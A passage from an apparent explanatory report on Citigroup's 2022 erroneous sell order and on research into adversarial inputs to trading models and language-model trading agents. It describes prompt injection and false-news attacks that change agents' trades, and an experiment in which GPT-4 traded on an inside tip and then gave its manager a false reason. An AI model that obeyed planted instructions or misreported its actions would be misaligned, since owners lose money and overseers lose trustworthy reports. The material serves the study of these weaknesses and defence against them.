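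The length of the list only partly explains why the trader missed the error. A second, short window headed "Final Trade Confirmation" then correctly showed 291 orders with a total value of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". The trader had already checked the value once and seen what looked like the right number, so another check may have seemed like a formality.

### Fourteen minutes of selling

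The orders then went to Citigroup's execution system.

| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader creates the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks stop some orders | 58 | $248 billion |
| The execution system rejects others | 7 | $7 billion |
| The execution algorithm receives the rest | 284 | $189 billion |
| Automatic controls suspend orders during the selling | 242 | $163 billion |
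| Orders still free to trade when the trader cancels | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Shares sold by then | Parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

The algorithm spread its sales over the rest of the day according to how much usually trades at each time, so unlike the selling program of May 2010, it should not have sped up when others traded more. It still sold about $100 million a minute on average, enough to pass the intended $58 million in about 35 seconds.

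One control suspended an order when the share's price had moved 15 percent since the order arrived. It stopped only eight orders, worth $2.4 billion. Staff had raised the threshold from 5 percent in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, and nobody had reviewed it since. The PRA found that a 5 percent threshold would have significantly reduced the amount sold.

Within five minutes of the first sales, an index of European shares outside the UK was just over 4 percent below its previous close. The broader Stoxx 600 fell by as much as 3 percent, and European shares briefly lost €300 billion in value, according to Fortune (2022). That loss was more than 200 times what Citigroup sold, because a lower price reduces the value of every share in a company, including those not being sold.

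Nordic markets were at the centre of the crash. The FCA's chart includes the main Danish and Swedish indices, and its scale runs down to 91 percent, which suggests that the worst-hit index fell by roughly 8 percent. Sweden's OMX 30 recovered most of its losses and ended the day 1.9 percent down. It was a public holiday in the UK, and Jacobsen, Skydsgaard and Cruise (2022) report in *Citi behind trade that caused brief European share plunge* that holidays had thinned trading, so there were probably fewer buyers than usual. The basket covered 13 countries, although early reports linked the error to an index of Swedish companies.

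The regulators say only that the selling "coincided" with the fall, although Citigroup confirmed to Reuters that its order caused the fall. Nasdaq's Stockholm exchange decided not to reverse the trades, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

### Monitoring staff looked elsewhere for the cause

Within seconds of the orders reaching the execution system, 284 alerts appeared on a monitoring screen, one for each order above $25 million. The alerts did not block any orders, but they showed that all the orders came from one desk and one trader. Like the emails that Knight's staff left unread in 2012, the alerts pointed to the source of the problem.

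The team that normally watched this screen was on leave and had handed over to another team at 8:48, eight minutes before the pop-up appeared. The usual team had also had one post vacant for a year. The covering team usually monitored clients' orders. As prices fell, its staff answered clients' questions, called Citigroup's trading desks and read newswires to find out what was happening. They did not pass on the alerts. After the trader had cancelled the order, a senior manager told them that Citigroup was responsible for the fall.

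A second monitoring team used different software, which filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. At 9:31, about 20 minutes after the cancellation, this team emailed the covering team. It got no reply and followed up four hours later.

The trader saw too many warnings to read, and the monitoring staff saw too few to judge the size of the problem. The software issued both sets of warnings for individual shares, but the problem was the size of the whole basket. A single alert giving the basket's total would probably have helped the monitoring staff. Unlike the trader, who ignored the total in the final confirmation, they had not already seen a false total that looked right.

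Citigroup's monitoring had failed in other ways before. In May 2018 an exchange rejected a pair of orders to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares because each was too large. The monitoring screen did not link the two, and staff noticed only the rejected purchase. They split it up and sent an order for 2 million shares without the matching sale. The order pushed up the closing price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning. The exchange's automatic limit had worked, but staff caused the loss by trying to get around it.

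In May 2021 a Citigroup system sent about 600 orders a second for one share, more than a million in half an hour. Four months earlier, a software bug had disabled the control against duplicate orders. That control also generated the alerts, so monitoring staff saw nothing unusual, and the exchange noticed the problem instead.

### How the trader found the mistake

At 9:07 the trader opened a risk system to check that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade correctly. It should have shown that Citigroup had a position equivalent to owning $1.075 billion of shares. Instead it showed the opposite position, equivalent to having sold $800 million of shares, mostly European, and the position was growing quickly. The trader went back to PTE, found the error and, after several attempts, cancelled the order at 9:10:30.

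The trader recognised the problem because they knew what the position should have been, which the monitoring staff did not. This is a good reason to have someone who understands a trade watch it. But the discovery was partly luck, because the trader had opened the risk system for another reason, and it came too late to prevent the crash. The cancellation did prevent the sale of up to $24.6 billion more, although automatic controls might have suspended some of those orders later.

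Software could have made a similar comparison before any selling began. The client's whole trade was worth roughly $1 billion, so it made no sense to sell $444 billion of shares to offset part of it. The check would have resembled the comparison of incoming and outgoing orders that could have stopped Knight's router. It would have worked only if someone had already recorded the client's trade, and it is unclear whether anyone had by 8:56.

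Automatic controls blocked or suspended about 94 percent of the mistaken basket by value, but the remaining orders were still worth more than 400 times what the trader had meant to sell. People had chosen these controls, and the weak ones had stayed in place for years. Citigroup also tested its systems one at a time, without following an order through all of them, so it was unlikely to find the gaps between them. On a different system, which quoted prices to clients, traders changed a size limit about 985 times in just over a year without the required approval, and 31 of these changes were increases.

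### The fines and the EU review

The FCA fined the firm £27,766,200. To calculate the fine, the FCA started with the £480.8 million that the London desks using PTE had earned since May 2013, when New York introduced its block on whole baskets. It took 15 percent of that and cut the result by 45 percent, largely because Citigroup had improved its controls and cooperated and because the PRA was also going to fine it. It then cut the remaining amount by 30 percent because the firm settled early.

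The PRA fined the firm £33,880,000, also after a 30 percent discount. This was the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised it. The PRA considered the failures more serious because it had repeatedly warned the firm about its trading controls since 2018.

BaFin fined Citigroup's German unit €12,975,000 (*Citigroup Global Markets Europe AG*, 2024). The unit had outsourced the monitoring of its algorithmic trading to London but remained responsible for it (Markets Media, 2024). At Zawya's exchange rates, the three fines came to about $92 million, nearly twice the trading loss.

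Citigroup fixed the most important gaps within two weeks of the error. It took 11 days to add a $4 billion hard block on baskets in London, which had gone without one for nine years. Citigroup also extended the block on orders above 95 percent of daily volume to cover execution algorithms, cut the limit on single orders from $2 billion to $250 million, and returned the 15 percent price threshold to 5 percent.

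The crash also led EU regulators to ask a sample of firms about their pre-trade controls. In January 2024, ESMA and national regulators began a fuller review of how firms set these controls, use hard and soft blocks, and oversee trading outsourced to other countries (ESMA, 2024). The review found that most firms had pre-trade controls but that their practices were "often divergent and not always robust", according to results published in July 2025 and reprinted in Mondo Visione's *ESMA Finds Convergence Opportunities For Pre-Trade Controls* (2025). ESMA's statement gave no figures, so it is unclear how many other firms could have made the same mistake.

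ESMA has since recommended making soft blocks harder to dismiss, for example by having traders re-enter an order's details, according to RegAlert's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). This might have helped at Citigroup if the check had required the trader to type the basket's total value, but typing 58 million into the same field again would have repeated the mistake.

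## Tests that alter the numbers a trading model reads

The order Citigroup's trader approved was so large that anyone who noticed the total would have known it was wrong. Other errors start with an input change that looks like ordinary market noise. Researchers have used recorded or simulated markets to test whether changes this small can reverse a trading model's forecast.

### Two shares that trigger a purchase

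Suppose a program compares the number of shares that buyers want at the best price (bids) with the number that sellers are offering (offers). It buys when

(bids − offers) / (bids + offers) > 0.2

A program might buy when the number of shares bid for minus the number on offer, divided by the total of both, is above 0.2. With 599 shares bid for and 400 on offer, the value is 199/999, or 0.1992, and the program does nothing. If someone bids for two more shares, the value rises to 201/1,001, or 0.2008, and the program buys. It might buy 5,000 shares, because the size of its order doesn't depend on how far the value is above 0.2.

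Traders use this ratio, the order imbalance, in practice. Fabre and Challet (2025), in *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks*, describe a large literature on using it to predict the next trade or price move.

Let *x* be the inputs, *f*(*x*) the program's decision, and *δ* a change to the inputs. The decision is sensitive to changes of size *ε* if some *δ* no larger than *ε* makes *f*(*x* + *δ*) differ from *f*(*x*). In *Adversarial trading*, Miot (2021) looks for the smallest *δ* that changes the decision. In the example, that *δ* is the withdrawal of one share by a seller, which makes the value 200/998, or 0.2004.

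As with the headline score, a change this small affects the decision only when the input is already near the threshold, or decision boundary. If buyers had bid for only 500 shares, it would have taken bids for another 101 to make the same program buy.

Tiny changes can also add up in a model with many inputs. Suppose a model sums 6,000 readings and buys if the total passes a threshold. Raising every reading by 0.001 raises the total by 6. If each reading instead goes up or down by 0.001 at random, most of the changes cancel out, and the total typically moves by only about 0.08 (0.001 × √6,000). A model's output can therefore change little under random noise but a lot when small changes all push it the same way. Researchers call an input altered to have this effect an adversarial example. Neural networks are more complicated than a sum, but they often behave much like one when the changes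 are very small. Models that read images or text have the same weakness.

### Misleading a model with real orders

Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading*, studied changes to a model's inputs that someone could make only by placing orders. They used Nasdaq order books for Ford, General Electric and Nvidia from September and October 2019. Each model took in a minute of data, with one reading every hundredth of a second, and predicted whether the price would rise, fall or stay about the same ten seconds later. Each reading was an average of the ten best buy prices and ten best sell prices, weighted by the number of shares at each price, so an extra order at any of those prices shifted it slightly.

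The researchers added random orders worth over $2 million to the recorded data, as well as much smaller orders calculated to mislead the model. Guessing would have been right 33 percent of the time.

| Stock and model | Accuracy on real data | With random orders | With misleading orders | Average value of misleading orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford, linear model | 34.7% | 34.4% | 16.7% | $26,808 |
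| Ford, feed-forward neural network | 36.6% | 33.1% | 7.2% | $24,055 |
| Ford, recurrent neural network | 36.4% | 37.3% | 21.8% | $10,340 |
| Nvidia, linear model | 34.2% | 37.5% | 29.0% | $53,805 |
| Nvidia, feed-forward neural network | 35.7% | 34.4% | 27.6% | $49,556 |
| Nvidia, recurrent neural network | 37.1% | 35.9% | 35.6% | $5,327 |

The misleading orders for Ford made up no more than 0.4 percent of the shares in the order book. Results for General Electric were similar. Nvidia was harder to manipulate because its shares traded much less and cost about $180, compared with $9 for Ford. Orders on the exchange must be for whole shares, so the possible changes for Nvidia were coarser.

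The researchers call this first test entirely unrealistic. To place these orders, a trader would have needed to know how the model worked internally, how the order book was about to change and which way the price would move.

In their second, more realistic test, they calculated a single fixed pattern of orders from past Ford data and applied it to later data, including on models it was not designed for. Of the correct forecasts it could have changed, the pattern designed for the feed-forward network made 40 percent wrong for the recurrent network but only 12 percent for the linear model. Without the pattern, the recurrent network was right only about 36 percent of the time, so the pattern turned at most about 15 percent of all the network's forecasts from right to wrong.

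The estimated cost averaged under $1 before fees, because gains and losses on any shares the trader ended up with roughly cancelled out. This estimate is probably too low, because traders in recorded market data cannot react to new orders. *LOB-Bench* (2025) notes that placing orders in a live market prompts others to trade, which usually moves prices against the person who placed them. Some of the orders resembled spoofing, which is illegal in the US.

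Whether such orders can mislead anyone depends on how far they are from the best price. Fabre and Challet trained a neural network on bitcoin and ether orders from Coinbase, a crypto exchange. Orders of $50,000 or more changed the network's price forecasts most when they were within a few hundredths of a percent of the best price. Spoofers usually place orders further away, as Sarao allegedly did. Aldrich and colleagues found that imbalances that deep in the E-mini book had little effect on prices. Fabre and Challet estimate that 31 percent of large orders over four days could have misled the market, but this doesn't show that anyone was spoofing. They also used only ten observations for each combination of order size and distance.

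### One fixed change to a price feed

In *Taking Over the Stock Market* (2020), Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues altered the prices on their way to the trading program instead of placing orders. They trained three neural networks on minute-by-minute share prices from late 2017. Each network used 25 minutes of data to predict whether a share would rise or fall over the next five minutes, and about two-thirds of its predictions were correct.

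The researchers then used data from three days in January 2018 to calculate small changes that would make the networks predict a rise, with one fixed set of changes for each network and each of five shares, including Apple and IBM. The changes averaged about 0.02 percent of the price, or a few cents on a $141 share. When the changes were applied to the next six weeks of data, the networks predicted a rise more than 92 percent of the time on average, although prices rose in only half of the samples.

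Random changes of the same size moved the share of predicted rises by no more than about 2 percentage points. In a wider test, they still seem to have flipped 16 to 18 percent of individual forecasts, but in both directions. An accidental error of a few cents can therefore change a single decision, but it is unlikely to keep a program buying.

The fixed changes were least effective in the week of 2 February, when the market fell sharply. The researchers had calculated the changes in a calmer market, which they think made it harder to disguise falling prices as rising ones.

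Changes designed for one network worked almost as well on the other two, producing the desired forecast 93 to 95 percent of the time for IBM and Apple. But all three networks used the same code to turn prices into 17 inputs, which probably gave them the same weakness. It is unclear whether the changes would work on a firm's private model that prepared its data differently. They might affect many traders at once if those traders all used the same free software.

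This attack requires no trades, and the attacker can prepare it weeks ahead. The difficult part is controlling the data feed, which requires either hacking it or running a dishonest broker. The false prices would also differ from those everyone else was receiving.

### Small orders that shift the whole input

A model can also fail when nobody has hacked its data feed or tried to mislead it. *Towards Robust Representations of Limit Orders Books for Deep Learning Models* (Wu, Mahfouz and colleagues, 2021) examines the usual way of turning an order book into numbers. Programs list the price and quantity of the best offer, then the second best, and so on, skipping prices with no orders. A new order at a skipped price moves every later entry down one place.

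The table shows five offers to sell from an example by Wu and colleagues, before and after someone offers one share at 10.03 and another at 10.06.

| Position in the list | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 100 shares at 10.02 | 100 shares at 10.02 |
| 2nd | 50 shares at 10.04 | 1 share at 10.03 |
| 3rd | 20 shares at 10.05 | 50 shares at 10.04 |
| 4th | 50 shares at 10.07 | 20 shares at 10.05 |
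| 5th | 10 shares at 10.12 | 1 share at 10.06 |

A person would see almost the same market, but four of the five positions now hold different numbers, and two of the original offers have dropped off this part of the list.

The researchers trained several models on ten days of trading in five Helsinki shares, then tested them after adding the smallest possible orders at empty prices on both sides of the order book. DeepLOB, a neural network designed for order books, was the most accurate of the models that used the standard list. Its accuracy fell from 77.3 to 51.4 percent, while a simple linear model's fell only from 53.0 to 49.4 percent.

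The solution to shifting positions was to give every price near the current one a fixed place in the input, with a zero wherever there were no orders. Adding one share then changes only one number, by one. With this layout, the small orders had almost no effect on accuracy, and a recurrent network's accuracy on unaltered data rose from 70.7 to 75.2 percent. A large misleading order would still appear as a large number.

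This experiment needs the least access of the three, since any trader can place a small order. Gaps between prices are common in shares whose minimum price step is small, and ordinary trading fills some of them. But the test filled gaps on both sides of the order book at once, which is probably a much more severe change than usually happens by chance. Wu and colleagues did not measure how often real trading causes a shift this large.

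### What newer studies add

Small input changes can still distort the forecasts of newer models. In *Targeted Manipulation*, Luszczynski (2025) trained a model on the daily share prices of 360 large US companies to forecast the next 20 days. Slightly altering past prices doubled the slope of its forecasts. A second program, trained to tell real prices from altered ones, was right only 57 percent of the time. The test assumed that an attacker had full access to the model. Because the prices were daily, a person would have hours to compare them with another source.

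DeepLOB does not always outperform simpler models. *StochLOB* (Abolghasemi, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2026) tested it on bitcoin data from Coinbase. At the shortest forecasting horizon, DeepLOB was right 63.4 percent of the time, compared with 66.1 percent for logistic regression, a simple linear method. The tests did not include placing small orders at empty prices, so they do not show whether Wu and colleagues' finding applies to newer models.

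Results in this field are hard to compare. *Representation Learning of Limit Order Book* (2025) attributes this to inconsistencies between studies, and Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Meets Wall Street*, point out that private financial data make results hard to reproduce. The evidence that small input changes can cause models to make errors is fairly strong, but much less is known about the models firms use.

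### From a wrong forecast to a losing trade

Goldblum, Nehemya, Wu and their colleagues measured wrong forecasts, not the trades that might follow. When DeepLOB failed, it almost always predicted that the price would stay about the same. A program that trades only on expected rises and falls would mostly do nothing. A market maker that relied on such forecasts to withdraw its offers before a fall could still lose money.

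Some programs also ignore uncertain forecasts. The model in *LOBERT* (2025) gives a forecast only when its confidence is above a set level. This could prevent some bad trades, but not when the altered input also raises the model's confidence above that level.

If a program acts on a wrong forecast, pre-trade controls on size and price would probably let the order through, as they would after a false headline. A limit on the program's total position would help more, especially if a false feed caused it to keep buying.

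Miot simulated the trades as well as the forecasts. The simulated market had 40 investors and a market maker that adjusted its prices according to whether the order book held more bids or offers. Miot then added a trader who did not know how the market maker worked and placed small orders designed to mislead a forecasting model. The market maker's average profit fell by 33 percent. But it also fell by 29 percent when the added trader placed orders at random, so most of the drop did not depend on designing the orders to mislead.

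The misleading trader lost money on average, while the investors did better than before. If real markets work the same way, this method would appeal more to someone who wants to cause harm than to someone who wants to profit.

None of these experiments produced a runaway series of orders like Knight's. Nehemya and colleagues suggest that misled programs could set off a chain reaction across the market, but they did not test this.

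### Defences and what they cost

Nehemya and colleagues trained two separate programs to detect altered prices, and gave them an unrealistic advantage by showing them the exact alteration in advance. One still failed to detect it. The other caught more of the altered data but raised many false alarms, and both got worse over the following weeks.

Retraining the forecasting model on a mixture of real and altered data, with 40 percent altered, cut the attack's success rate from over 90 percent to about 70 percent, but it also lowered the model's accuracy on real data from almost 70 percent to just under 60. If a program gains $1 when it is right and loses $1 when it is wrong, it earns an average of 40 cents per trade at 70 percent accuracy and 20 cents at 60 percent. A trader might reasonably prefer risking an attack to giving up half the profit every day.

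Smoothing the input has a similar drawback. In the first version of their paper, Wu and colleagues blurred the quantities across neighbouring prices. This kept the recurrent network's forecasts stable when the researchers added small orders, but lowered its accuracy from 75.2 to 65.9 percent.

Training a model on altered prices does not always reduce its accuracy. *Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging* (2025) reports on neural networks that trade to offset the risk of another investment. Training them on deliberately difficult price changes improved their results on real data from March 2020 onwards for every company tested, possibly because it prepared them for a market that differed from their original training data.

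Abolghasemi and colleagues added random disturbances during training, mostly small but occasionally very large. Accuracy stayed about the same on ordinary data and improved in some of the most turbulent periods. *Robust Market Making with Hawkes Order Flow and Price Impact* (2026) trains a market-making program against a simulated opponent that makes market conditions worse. It also includes the effect of trades on prices, which an earlier version of the method left out. Zeng and colleagues caution that researchers have tested many defences only on simplified data.

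The simplest defence against a false price feed is to compare prices from several brokers. This costs money, and small timing differences can look like errors. It also would not help against misleading orders on the exchange, because every broker would correctly report the same order book.

People watching live would struggle to spot any of these changes. Goldblum and colleagues show one altered order book that looks the same as the original, but the model's forecast was wrong. They suggest testing a model with such attacks before deployment, because replaying past prices may never reveal its worst behaviour. Staff would then have time to change the inputs, set a position limit or reject the model.

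## Tests that alter what language-model trading agents read

Trading agents read words as well as numbers, so a single false sentence can change what they buy or sell. Researchers have tested these agents in simulated trading by adding false news, changing how news is presented, and corrupting the agents' records of their own holdings. They have also rerun agents on identical inputs, and some decisions changed.

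### Agents with access to customers' accounts

Adoni reports in *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent* (2026) that brokers serving private investors began connecting language-model agents to customers' accounts in early 2026. A customer typically links a general-purpose assistant, such as Claude or ChatGPT, through a connector that lets the assistant look up data and place orders. Nine of ten major brokers and platforms with such connectors allow Claude, so many agents may share the same weaknesses.

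By late May, the US broker Robinhood was letting customers' agents trade shares in a test version. Adoni reports that Robinhood released agent accounts in July and that they attracted at least 50,000 of its roughly 14 million active users within a month. Interactive Brokers and Public.com have introduced similar services, according to Wang and Saxena's *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026). Interactive Brokers advertised its version in June as "informed by agentic technology, controlled by the client".

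It is unclear how much these agents trade. The chief executive of ThinkMarkets, another broker, told Adoni that most customers used its connector for analysis and research, although trading through it was growing.

Robinhood's safeguards are mostly preset limits and live monitoring. Customers can restrict the money and assets an agent can access, see what it does, and disconnect it. They may not get to approve every order beforehand, because agents show a preview only "when appropriate". The company told Adoni that customers are "solely responsible" for how their agents are built and what they do. But people use agents partly to avoid watching the market, so many will presumably learn about a bad trade only afterwards.

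### False news and planted instructions

Wang and Saxena tested a simple agent on 15 US stocks, including Apple and Tesla, and collected about 10,000 decisions. For each decision, the agent received a day's prices, standard indicators calculated from past prices, its holdings, its available cash and news. It then chose whether to buy, sell or hold, and how many shares to trade. The researchers recorded its decision on the genuine input, added a false item, and checked whether the action or the number of shares changed.

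Some of the items were false information, such as an invented event or made-up indicator readings. Others were planted instructions that told the model to ignore its rules, an attack known as prompt injection. False information changed the decision in 62 percent of 3,750 runs, and planted instructions did so in 14 percent of 3,000. A quarter of the planted instructions tried to misuse tools that this agent did not have. Excluding those, planted instructions changed the decision in 16 percent of runs.

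The gap probably exists because a planted instruction conflicts with the agent's task, while false news looks like the information its owner told it to act on. Defences against planted instructions therefore do little against false news. The agent can follow its owner's rules exactly and still make the wrong trade, as happened with the false tweet of 2013.

Wang and Saxena repeated the unaltered input 150 times and the decision never changed, so the changes were not random. In a test with invented events, 87 percent of the changed decisions went in the direction the event implied. Two false claims changed the decision on all 15 stocks in every run. In a separate test on three stocks, a single false claim still changed every decision when the researchers added up to 240 other headlines. But those headlines were general market commentary, so the test does not show what the agent would do if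 another outlet denied the story.

The agent distinguished between companies, and false news about one changed its decisions about another only 7 percent of the time. But it could not look anything up, so it could not check whether a story was true. An agent with web access might search for confirmation and discover the hoax, or it might find several copies of the same false headline, as a careful reader could have in April 2025.

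Subtler changes seem to have less effect. In *AutoRedTrader*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) made small changes to genuine news and tested an agent on Bitcoin data. About 27 percent of its decisions changed, although 69 percent of the items it retrieved were false. They also altered the agent's instructions, so the news alone might have changed fewer decisions. Giving the agent a summary of past prices to compare with the news made it harder to mislead.

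### Why the same false item works on one day and fails on another

Given false indicator readings, Wang and Saxena's agent changed its decision 91 percent of the time when it had been about to hold, but only 12 percent when it had been about to buy. In the buy cases, the genuine indicators already supported a purchase, so the false ones gave it little reason to change. The thresholds in simpler programs have a similar effect. The hold cases involved ten stocks and the buy cases five others, so other differences between the stocks may also have contributed.

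In a smaller test on five stocks, false news changed 70 percent of decisions when the owner set the agent to trade aggressively and 28 percent when set to trade cautiously. Under the cautious setting, no decisions changed on the three stocks the agent had been about to hold, but 70 percent still changed on the two it had been about to buy. A firm that tested the agent only on a quiet day could therefore wrongly conclude that it was safe.

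A changed decision often involved a large trade, but it did not always lose money. In a two-month simulation, the agent could spend up to $20,000, half of it borrowed, and it spent about $16,000 each time a false item prompted a purchase. A single false item made little difference to the final balance. Repeated false good news raised the balance by $1,309 on average, mostly because one stock happened to rise, and repeated false bad news lowered it by $309. An owner who looked only at the balance might not notice that someone else was influencing the trades.

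### The same claim with a different presentation

Wang and Saxena found that one false claim changed the agent's decision in every run, but not once they removed the signs of credibility around it and left the claim itself alone. This suggests that the agent was responding to how trustworthy the text looked, since it had no evidence for or against the claim. They tested one claim about one stock, with five runs for each wording, so the result is more an example than a reliable measurement. Genuine breaking news has the same signs of credibility, so a filter that removed them would also stop the agent from reacting to real events.

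Presentation can also change in ways that people cannot see, because a computer reads the codes behind the text rather than the shapes on the screen. In *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026) altered headlines so that they looked normal to a human reader but misled a language model. They tested nine models that score the tone of news, inside a trading system that combined those scores with a separate price forecast.

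*AI Agent Observability in Finance*, a survey by Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), reports that altering the headlines on just one day cut annual returns by 3.67 percentage points on average and by up to 17.7 points. FinBERT, an older and much smaller language model for financial text, misread 67 percent of the headlines altered one way and 99 percent of those altered another.

A person approving each trade could not spot this kind of change by reading the headline. Software could detect it fairly easily by checking the text for unusual codes before the model reads it, but this check would not detect an ordinary false sentence.

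### Newer models and teams of agents

Wang and Saxena's main agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024. They argue that private investors need a fast, inexpensive model because news quickly loses its trading value. But customers who connect their own assistants may use much stronger models.

The researchers also tested other models on three stocks, using the 12 invented events that had worked best on the main agent. In one version of the test, the false item came after the genuine news and was labeled adversarial. In the other, it came first and looked like an ordinary headline.

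| Model | Decisions changed, labelled item | Decisions changed, unlabelled item |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 34% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 70% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 46% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 appeared immune when the item was labelled, but not when the label was removed. The item's position also changed, so it is unclear which change mattered more. Real hoaxes do not come with labels, so the second column is the better guide to their effect. The main agent's 62 percent result came from labelled items and might have been higher without the labels.

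GPT-5, a more capable model that reasons before it answers, changed 45 percent of its decisions in a separate test with five strong items on five stocks. GPT-4o-mini changed 65 percent and GPT-4o 44 percent. GPT-5 was much less likely than GPT-4o-mini to act on invented events but more likely to act on false indicators. GPT-5's figure is less certain because some of its changes may have been ordinary variation. The researchers could not adjust its randomness, so they compared its decisions with the most common of three answers to the genuine input, and they did not include it in the 150 repeat runs.

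None of these models was among the best available by late 2026. The weakness existed in models from three companies, but the results do not show how common it is in the newest ones.

Dividing the work among several agents reduced the effect of false information in some arrangements. Wang and Saxena compared a single agent with three kinds of team on eight stocks. False information changed 75 percent of the single agent's decisions. It changed 9 percent of decisions when three analyst agents reported separately to another agent that combined their views for the trader, and 28 percent in a chain where a risk reviewer checked the news analyst's work.

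Debate gave almost no protection. The figure was 74 percent when three analysts discussed the news over two rounds. They repeated the false claim to one another until the repetition looked like agreement, much as journalists and social media accounts did with the tariff headline. In the arrangements that gave more protection, the false story still appeared in the analysts' messages, but the trader usually received a more cautious summary and did not act on the story.

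### False records of the agent's own holdings

An agent also reads its own account records, and an error there can do more damage than a false headline. In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) disturbed one part of a trading system at a time. They compared a free-form agent, which chose its own tools and steps, with a fixed-sequence agent, which always went from analysis to decision to placing an order. Each started with $5,000 and traded about 100 Nasdaq stocks, using recorded prices from one October.

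| What the researchers altered | Free-form agent's return | Fixed-sequence agent's return |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.8% | 0.9% to 1.0% |
| Nothing, but with genuine news added | 11.6% | No figure |
| The news | 5.3% | 5.8% |
| The agent's instructions | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| The stored history of its trades | 1.9% | −0.2% |
| The current holdings it read | 9.8% | −61.0% |

False news more than halved the free-form agent's return compared with genuine news. At one point this agent had 77 percent of its money in a single stock, while the fixed-sequence agent never had more than 19 percent in one. Yan and colleagues conclude that the fixed sequence limited the damage. This is plausible, but it is hard to say how much the false news affected the fixed-sequence agent. There is no result for it with genuine news, and its 5.8 percent return with false news was well above its returns in unaltered tests.

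The 61 percent loss came from a loop much like Knight Capital's in 2012. The fixed-sequence agent kept selling a stock after it had none left, because the software still listed the stock as owned. The agent's positions averaged about six and a half times the value of the account. A real broker would probably have stepped in long before that. The exchange's records were correct throughout, so a program that compared them with what the agent was reading could have stopped the trading after the first mismatch.

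This test does not show that free-form agents are safer. The researchers gave the free-form agent the opposite error by telling it that it owned none of a stock, so it kept buying. Prices were rising that month, so repeated buying made money and repeated selling lost it. The results might have been reversed in a falling market.

An agent can also lose track of its holdings without anyone altering its account records. In another test, Yan and colleagues gave the free-form agent false prices that crashed and then recovered. It bought shares, sold them all the next day, and a day later acted as if it still owned nine Apple shares.

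The test lasted only one month, so differences of a few percentage points could be partly luck. The simulation also left out trading costs, which makes the results of an agent that trades often look better than they should. With altered instructions, the free-form agent made 391 trades instead of 47. If the average trade were $500 and trading costs were 0.1 percent, 391 trades would cost about $196, or 4 percent of the starting money, compared with about $24 for 47 trades.

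### Different decisions on identical inputs

Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, ran seven models more than 4,700 times on identical inputs to see whether they repeated their decisions. The three tasks were reviewing suspicious payments, checking proposed trades against a portfolio's limits, and dealing with errors in data. Each task had 50 invented cases, and a model could use several software tools before choosing one of three answers. Khatchadourian turned the models' randomness setting to zero.

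The larger commercial models, versions of Claude and Gemini from 2025, were repeatable in only 50 to 96 percent of cases. In the main results, a case counts as repeatable only if every run gives the same decision, and each case had either three or eight runs. Even the least repeatable model may therefore have been fairly consistent from run to run. If a model gives its usual answer 92 percent of the time, all eight runs will agree only about half the time, because 0.92⁸ is about 0.51.

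Smaller models were almost perfectly repeatable, but they were right only 20 to 42 percent of the time, about as often as if they had guessed among three answers. *DFAH-Bench* (2026), a follow-up by the same researcher, notes that an agent may repeat a decision because it keeps overlooking the same fact, or may reach the same decision through different checks.

These figures are only a rough guide to trading agents. In a later revision, Khatchadourian dropped the portfolio task, the closest of the three to trading, because its totals and labels were inconsistent.

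The results are consistent with Wang and Saxena's 150 unchanged decisions. Their agent made each decision with a single query to a model, while Khatchadourian's agents took several steps, and a small difference in an early step could affect all the later ones. The models and tasks also differed. Still, an owner cannot assume that an agent is repeatable just because another one was.

### Reviewing a decision afterwards

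Suppose an agent reads false bad news on Monday and sells 500 shares, and on Friday its owner asks why. The agent's reasoning may look sensible, because selling on bad news is normal. The mistake is in the input, and someone may have corrected or deleted the story by Friday. The reviewer therefore needs a copy of what the agent read, with its source and arrival time, to compare with what the outlet published.

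A copy of what the agent read may not be enough for a reviewer to tell whether the agent reacted to how the information was presented. A screenshot of an invisibly altered headline looks the same as the original, so the reviewer needs the exact data the agent received. To find out whether the wording made a claim seem credible, the reviewer has to run the decision again with different wording.

If the agent's decisions vary when nothing changes, a single rerun proves little. An agent that sells in 80 percent of runs will fail to repeat its sale one time in five, even if every record is accurate. A reviewer would have to run it many times both with and without the headline. If the agent sold in 80 of 100 runs with the headline and 30 of 100 without it, the headline probably mattered. If it still sold in 78 of 100 runs without the headline, the reviewer could not confidently blame the headline.

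The model may also have changed by Friday, because its maker can update it without telling the owner. Ren and colleagues argue that a reviewer needs records of five things:

- the inputs, with the times they arrived
- the agent's stated reasoning
- the link between each order and its purpose
- the version and settings of the model
- anything a person did to approve or change the order

They found no study of trading agents that recorded all five, and the closest recorded three. They treat this count as provisional because they could read some of the studies only in summary. The count also covers only research, and brokers may keep better records than researchers do.

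An agent's explanation of its own trades may be wrong. In an experiment that Ren and colleagues describe, GPT-4 acted as a trader under pressure and received an inside tip. It traded on the tip in most runs and usually gave its manager a different reason. A reviewer who relied on its report would have accepted a false account, although this was an old model in an artificial situation.

Memory makes the search harder, because many agents save their conclusions and use them later. Ren and colleagues give an invented example in which a false headline on day 1 leads an agent to store a favourable view of a company. The agent buys shares on days 3 and 5, and a loss on day 9 prompts a review. The headline does not appear in the news for either purchase date, so the reviewer can find it only if the records show which stored view each order relied on. None of the agent designs that Ren and colleagues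 reviewed kept such a record.

When agents work in a team, anyone reviewing a failure must also work out which agent made the mistake. In a test outside finance, the best automatic method identified the responsible agent in 53.5 percent of failed runs, but identified the step that caused the failure in only 14.2 percent.

A firm that reviews only losing trades may miss many bad decisions. *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, another study covered by Ren and colleagues, found that the median loss from a successful attack on a team of trading agents was zero, so such a firm would have missed at least half of these attacks.

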